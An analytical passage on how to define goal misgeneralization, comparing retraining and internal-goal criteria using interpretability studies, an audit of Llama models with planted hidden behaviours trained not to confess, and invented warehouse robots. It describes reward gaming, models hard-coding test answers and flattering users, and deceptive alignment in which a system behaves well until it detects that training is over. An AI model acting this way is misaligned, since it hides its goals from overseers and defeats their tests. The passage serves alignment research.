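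If "goal" is defined too loosely, everything has one. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a bottle cap perfectly "optimizes" the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Shah and colleagues therefore look for a non-trivial task on which the model scores close to the maximum.

### The retrained model is another model

The main objection to the retraining criterion is that it tests the wrong system. Hubinger and colleagues note that once training ends, a network's actions no longer depend on the base objective. The cause of the failure is now in the failed system's weights, and run B produces a network with different weights. If ten chatbots trained with R\* behave well, their developers learn something about R, but not what the failed chatbot is pursuing or where else it will misbehave.

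The objection doesn't apply when run B exactly repeats run A, but in that case the training log had already settled the result.

An agent's apparent goal can also change during training, as it does in one of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds. The agent is rewarded for chopping trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left, and it never stops learning. It first becomes good at chopping, then destroys nearly all the trees and gets almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learns to chop sustainably. The reward is correct throughout. Just before the trees run out, the agent behaves as if its goal is to chop as fast as possible, but a retraining test that scored only the final agent would find no failure.

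A defender of the test can reply that designers can't write a network's weights by hand. They choose a reward, a set of training situations and a starting model, and then use whatever network training produces. To do better next time, they need to know which of these choices to change. They couldn't learn that by finding a wrong goal inside the failed network, since *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* lists both misspecified rewards and accidental correlations in the environment as possible sources of such goals.

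This is a good reply for anyone planning another training run. It doesn't help a hospital or regulator deciding whether to keep using an existing system, because they didn't choose the training process and may be unable to repeat it. The objection therefore limits the test's uses but doesn't make its results wrong.

### Problems with internal goals

Definitions by internal goals also have problems, the first being that a goal and a reward are different kinds of thing. The coin reward assigns numbers to six moves in a corridor, while a goal can concern anything the system represents, including people and events outside the training environment. If an agent's goal were to please whoever placed the coin, we would have to translate between the goal and the coin reward to tell whether they matched, and different translations could give different answers. Hubinger and colleagues' terms show the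 same gap, because training uses the base objective to select among possible systems, while the system uses the mesa-objective to select among possible outputs.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives a more worrying example, a policy whose goal is to maximize the number its supervisor records. This goal concerns the physical process of giving rewards, so a policy that pursues it can earn a high score under any reward function. Replacing R with R\* would change which behaviour produces a high number but wouldn't necessarily discourage the goal.

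Many policies may also have no goal to find. Hubinger and colleagues say that a learned algorithm need not have a mesa-objective, and that image classifiers generally perform no optimization of their own. They leave open whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* calls the extent to which existing single-part networks plan towards internal goals an important open question, and argues only that such planning will become more common. A definition that requires an internal goal could therefore exclude many of the failures that people now call goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues say that such failures can occur without mesa-optimization, and that their own experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

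Finally, even if a system has an internal goal, there is "no established methodology for reliably attributing goals to agentic systems" (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*). Even investigators who inferred the coin agent's goal from the part of it that estimated future reward would have wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall.

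### What researchers have found inside trained systems

The best evidence for internal planning comes from a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. No one programmed a planning procedure into it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that the network stores its future moves in certain *channels*, grids of internal activity that correspond to squares on the board. It builds plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and drops routes that run into obstacles.

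They tested this by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 channels that held plans cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 percent, while erasing 37 others cut it by 10.5 percent. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still cut it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. By altering the channels for box and agent movements, they could make the network choose a different move 88.1 percent of the time. They found similar channels in four other networks trained separately.

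This is strong evidence of a plan but weaker evidence about what the plan is for, because a target in Sokoban is always a marked square. As with the red doors, a network that planned towards targets would look the same as one that planned towards anything with that marking, until someone separated the marking from the targets.

Arghal and colleagues studied a much larger system, the language model GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through grids towards a goal square. They trained probes to decode its internal activity and recovered a rough map of its own position and the goal's, as well as plans several steps long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. After the model had reasoned in words, its activity contained less information about the map and more about the next move.

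The researchers had told the model where to go, so the probes recovered the location of an assigned goal rather than an unknown one. The behavioural results show why finding an unknown goal would be harder. In one set of grids, the model could see a key that opened nothing. It picked up the key in 17 percent of trials, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were towards it. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3 percent of trials. Its moves alone can't show whether the model had a weak goal of collecting keys, had a habit from text in which keys are useful, or misunderstood the task.

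Audits of models with planted behaviours are closer to the practical problem, because the investigators don't know what they are looking for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then trained the models not to confess.

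An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was correct.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many automatically written text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Changing internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

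The most successful tool used no information from inside the model. Tools that read or changed internal activity raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models, but made results slightly worse on average on the models with stronger training against confession. The honesty tool often made models report misalignment they didn't have, which led the investigator to pursue false leads.

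An investigator may fail to use helpful evidence from inside a model. In a model that hard-coded answers to test cases, one tool found internal features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. But in another model, the same tool helped the investigator discover a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone.

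These figures may be too optimistic for failures that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a network, so planted behaviours may be easier to find. On the other hand, a more capable investigator might do better. Either way, a correct guess identifies only the model's behaviour and doesn't show that the model represents a goal, so the audits test a weaker claim than an internal-goal definition requires.

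### Three warehouse robots

Three invented robots show where the definitions disagree. Each robot is supposed to carry parcels to a loading door.

The **lamp robot** has only reflexes. It turns towards a green lamp and steps around whatever is in front of it. In training, the lamp always hung over the loading door. After training, someone moves the lamp to a window, and the robot takes its parcels there. The reward was correct, and new training runs with the same reward produce robots that do the same thing.

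The scanning robot predicts the results of its actions and chooses those that lead to the most scans. Training rewarded it for every scan, so it scans one parcel over and over. When robots are trained with a reward for loading parcels instead, they load parcels.

The charging robot plans routes to a charger behind the loading door. The door opens only after a delivery, so the robot always delivers. Its reward was correct, and it has never failed a test.

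| Definition | Lamp robot | Scanning robot | Charging robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining: does the failure persist under R\*? | Yes: goal misgeneralization | No: specification gaming | No failure, so no verdict |
| Hubinger and colleagues: does a mesa-objective differ from the training reward? | No mesa-objective | No, it matches the flawed reward | Yes |
| *The Alignment Problem*: does an internal goal conflict with what people want? | No internal goal | Yes | Yes |
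| Langosco and colleagues: is test reward low and the behaviour goal-directed? | Probably yes | No under R, yes under R\* | Not until it fails |
| Shah and colleagues: does it competently pursue an unintended goal after correct feedback? | Yes | No, the feedback was wrong | Not until it fails |

The disagreement over the lamp robot is about whether a goal needs a mechanism. The robot predicts nothing, so it has no goal under the two definitions based on internals. But it reliably brings parcels to the lamp, and the agent mixture would probably explain this behavior better than the device mixture, because "reach the lamp" is one of a few possible goals, while the robot's set of reflexes is one of a great many possible sets. The difference matters in practice because, if someone put a fence around the window with a gap at the back, a robot that planned routes to the lamp could look for the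 gap, but the lamp robot might keep pushing against the fence. The wrong-reward experiments showed that a failure can persist without a goal behind it.

The definitions disagree about whether the scanning robot's goal is wrong because of its content or because of its origin. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* counts the goal as misaligned because nobody wants a robot that pursues scans. Hubinger and colleagues would call the robot an outer alignment failure, because its objective is exactly what training rewarded. The retraining test and Shah and colleagues' definition also attribute the fault to the reward. Langosco and colleagues' definition requires a low score, which excludes this robot unless the investigators score it under R\*.

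Definitions that start from a failure cannot identify the charging robot's problem until someone leaves the loading door open and the robot drives through without a parcel. The retraining test would then classify the failure as goal misgeneralization, since R was already the intended reward. A definition by internal goals can identify the problem earlier, but only because the example stipulates the robot's goal. Investigators with a real robot would have to find the charger goal using tools like those in the audits.

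The same problem is more serious if the system understands that it is in training. Both *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* and Hubinger and colleagues describe *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves well during training because this serves a different long-term goal. Good behaviour makes people more likely to deploy the system and training less likely to change its goal. Such a system could pass every behavioural test until it detected that training was over. Leaving the door open would expose the charging robot, but a deceptive system might recognize the open door as a test and behave well.

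### Which definition for which purpose?

Developers planning another training run should use the retraining criterion, because it concerns the choices they can make. The lamp robot's designers would learn from it that they should stop adjusting the reward, while the scanning robot's designers would learn that they should fix theirs.

An internal-goal definition addresses the right question for decisions about an existing system, especially one that might behave well only while people are watching. However, current methods can't show that a system has no wrong goal. An investigator who finds an internal plan for something harmful has good reason to withdraw the system, but learns much less from finding nothing.

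Shah and colleagues' definition is the most practical for describing failures after they happen. It doesn't require access to the weights, and it applies to systems trained without rewards, such as Gopher, which produced an unnecessary question about the number 6. The agent and device mixtures are more precise, but they suit small simulated worlds, where researchers can list the possible goals and calculate how well each one explains a path.
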